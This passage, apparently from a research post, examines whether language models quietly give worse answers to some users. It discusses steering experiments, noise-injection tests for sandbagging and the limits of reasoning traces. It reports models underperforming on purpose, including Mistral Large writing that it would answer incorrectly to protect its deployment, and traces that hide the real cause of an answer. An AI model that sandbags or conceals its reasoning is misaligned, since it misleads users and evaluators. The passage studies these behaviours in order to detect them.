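The random push serves as a placebo. It changed almost nothing, so the disturbance of steering itself is unlikely to explain the other results.

The first column does not fit the usual account of sandbagging, because the model stuck to the truth more often for the user it represented as uneducated. But the second column shows that it also rejected 36% of that user's valid corrections, compared with 0.5% of the educated user's.

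Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the model's readiness to give in from its ability to tell right corrections from wrong ones. That ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right corrections accepted, F is the share of wrong corrections accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The result is 0.78 without steering, 0.70 for the educated user and 0.64 for the uneducated one. These are all low and fairly similar, so steering seems mainly to have changed how readily the model gave in. The estimate for the educated user is the shakiest, because z changes quickly near 100%.

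A commenter called aphyer objected that an assistant should defer more to people who are likely to know better. That is reasonable in general, but whether it helps depends on how often the user is right. If the model keeps its first answer whenever it rejects a correction, the figures imply that the educated user ends up with more correct answers than the uneducated one only when at least 62% of the corrections are right. According to the post, the user also gave no argument, and the model's concessions were shortest for educated users, which suggests that the model didn't redo the arithmetic.

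The experiment strongly suggests that a representation of the user can change whether an answer is right, because the correct answer was already in the conversation and the text was the same in every condition. It doesn't show that the model changed its answer for a purpose. The model may have learned that educated people like agreement, or only that they are usually right. The experiment also tested just one old model, and it tested the model's response to a challenge, which is different from answering a learner's question for the first time.

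### How far to trust the steering

Newer work gives reasons to be cautious about what steering changes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user after a real conversation. They compress the relevant activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They train the compression so that the second copy makes the same guesses about the user as the first. Editing the 128 numbers then changes those guesses.

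In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit changed the targeted trait in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. But untargeted traits changed 37% of the time. An edit meant to turn a native speaker into a learner could therefore also alter the model's predictions of schooling or country, the same problem that written profiles have.

Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements work badly on ordinary conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, one such probe scored 0.99 out of 1 when users stated their traits and 0.43 when the model had to infer them. A probe trained on "I am not a native speaker" might therefore miss what the model infers from a learner's grammar.

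Yan, Wu and Le (2026) emphasise in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that finding a trait in a model's activations doesn't prove that it affects the answer. They measured how activations differed between conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age and matched neutral ones. Removing that difference while the model wrote its reply could suppress the change that the hints caused in its film recommendations, and general benchmark scores stayed largely intact. This often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Removing one trait without affecting the others worked only for some models and traits.

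When a conversation hinted at two traits, the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes for each trait alone. A learner's message may hint at country, schooling and proficiency together, so adding up their separate effects could overstate the total.

Removing the model's representation of the user would avoid the main weakness of the correction baseline, because it could remove the clue to the writer's identity while leaving the grammatical errors in place. If the representation of a non-native writer were removed, Model M, which misreads the questions, should still score 80% on questions in non-native English, while Model T, which tailors its answers, should rise from 80% to 90%.

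The researcher would also have to remove a random direction as a control, and check that accuracy on standard English doesn't rise too. The direction for "non-native writer" might overlap with whatever the model uses to parse unusual grammar, in which case removing it could help or harm comprehension. The strength of the intervention also matters. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) steers models towards a state with no information about the user, which is close to what this test needs. In that study, steering too hard towards a demographic group made the replies break down until they contained only the group's name. A drop in accuracy at that strength wouldn't show whether the model was tailoring its answers.

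### Adding noise to recover a hidden ability

Random damage to a model should rarely make it much better at a test. If it does, the damage may have broken something that was holding the model back. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, built a test on this idea:

1. Score the model on a benchmark (b).
2. Add random numbers to the model's weights, starting with very small ones, and score it again at each of 100 increasing noise levels.
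3. Repeat this with five different sets of random numbers and take the best score (m).
4. Calculate the improvement ratio, φ = m/b.

They tried it on models that underperformed for three different reasons. Some had instructions to answer incorrectly, and others had training that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but it also read a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well in maths. These are some of the ratios:

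| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | φ, normal | φ, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Mistral 7B, school science | Instruction | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Normal models can score slightly above 1 by chance, because the method keeps the best of about 500 attempts. The underperforming models improved far more. With the right noise, Mistral Large went from 66.6% to 100% on 30 problems.

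The largest ratios may not show that noise recovered hidden knowledge. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3 Medium started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that is choosing wrong answers on purpose will score higher if noise makes it guess at random, even if the noise recovers no knowledge. Random guessing can't explain Mistral Large's perfect score, because it wouldn't produce 30 correct answers in open-ended arithmetic.

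None of these three settings varies the user. To adapt the test, researchers would run it once with a learner's profile and once with a placebo. A high ratio only with the learner's profile would suggest that the profile was suppressing an ability the model still had.

A typical accuracy gap may be too small for this test to detect. If a model scores 80% for learners and 90% for others, noise that recovered the whole loss would give a ratio of 1.125, but one normal model in the study reached 1.14 by luck. The larger drops in the biography experiments should be detectable. If noise recovered everything that Llama 3 8B lost on SciQ with the less educated Iranian's biography, the ratio would be 1.34. But the educated American's biography would give 1.32, so without the placebo a researcher could easily mistake a general effect of biographies for sandbagging.

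A high ratio wouldn't show that the model answered worse on purpose either. Noise might restore accuracy by stopping the model from playing the user's character or from being distracted by the mention of his fishing. Tice and colleagues also caution that they have only one example of a model underperforming without being instructed or specially trained to, and that the method may not work on behaviour learned in ordinary training. That would include user-dependent errors if they come from imitation or from raters.

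### What a reasoning trace can and cannot show

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this trace can be the most direct evidence of a goal. Mistral Large wrote in one trace that the correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give an incorrect one. The two noisy versions that scored 100% did not write anything similar.

The equivalent for a learner would be a reasoning trace in which the model works out the role of air pressure, notes that the user probably won't check, and chooses cold air as its answer. A remark such as "the user is still learning English, so keep it simple" is much weaker evidence. It shows that the user's proficiency was part of the reasoning, but a model could write the same thing before giving an accurate answer in short words.

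A trace can also leave out what caused the answer. *AI Deception* describes an experiment in which a model had to say whether a Black man or a White woman was trying to buy drugs. When the researchers swapped the suspicious behaviour between the two, the model cited different evidence in its explanation, but its choice still followed race and gender, which it never mentioned.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that much newer models also rarely mention the user in their reasoning. They gave Claude the names and e-mail addresses of 280 users and kept the tasks the same. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence in its predictions about its own behaviour fell by 5 percentage points. Across the main experiments, only 0.84% of the 14,066 reasoning traces they checked mentioned the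 user. For Claude Sonnet they could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have dropped some mentions, but the change in confidence persisted when they turned reasoning off.

In a comparison of 24 models, newer models in most families mentioned the user less often in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user in 30% of traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3% and still behaved differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. So a search for "learner" in a current model's reasoning could find nothing even if the user's English had changed the answer.

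These experiments measured confidence, grading and the handling of borderline requests, not factual accuracy. Small pilots with more objective questions, which Sonnet could answer almost perfectly, showed no effect of the user's identity. That is mildly reassuring about easy factual questions, although none of the users in the pilots were learners of English.

How the model gets information about the user may also affect what appears in the trace. When Zhong and colleagues stated a user's expertise, Claude discussed the user in up to 25% of its replies for some identities, and turning reasoning off weakened the effect much more than it had for recognised names. A stated profile such as "I am still learning English" may therefore leave more evidence in the reasoning than grammatical errors do. A study that relies on stated profiles could overstate how informative traces are for learners who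 never mention their English.
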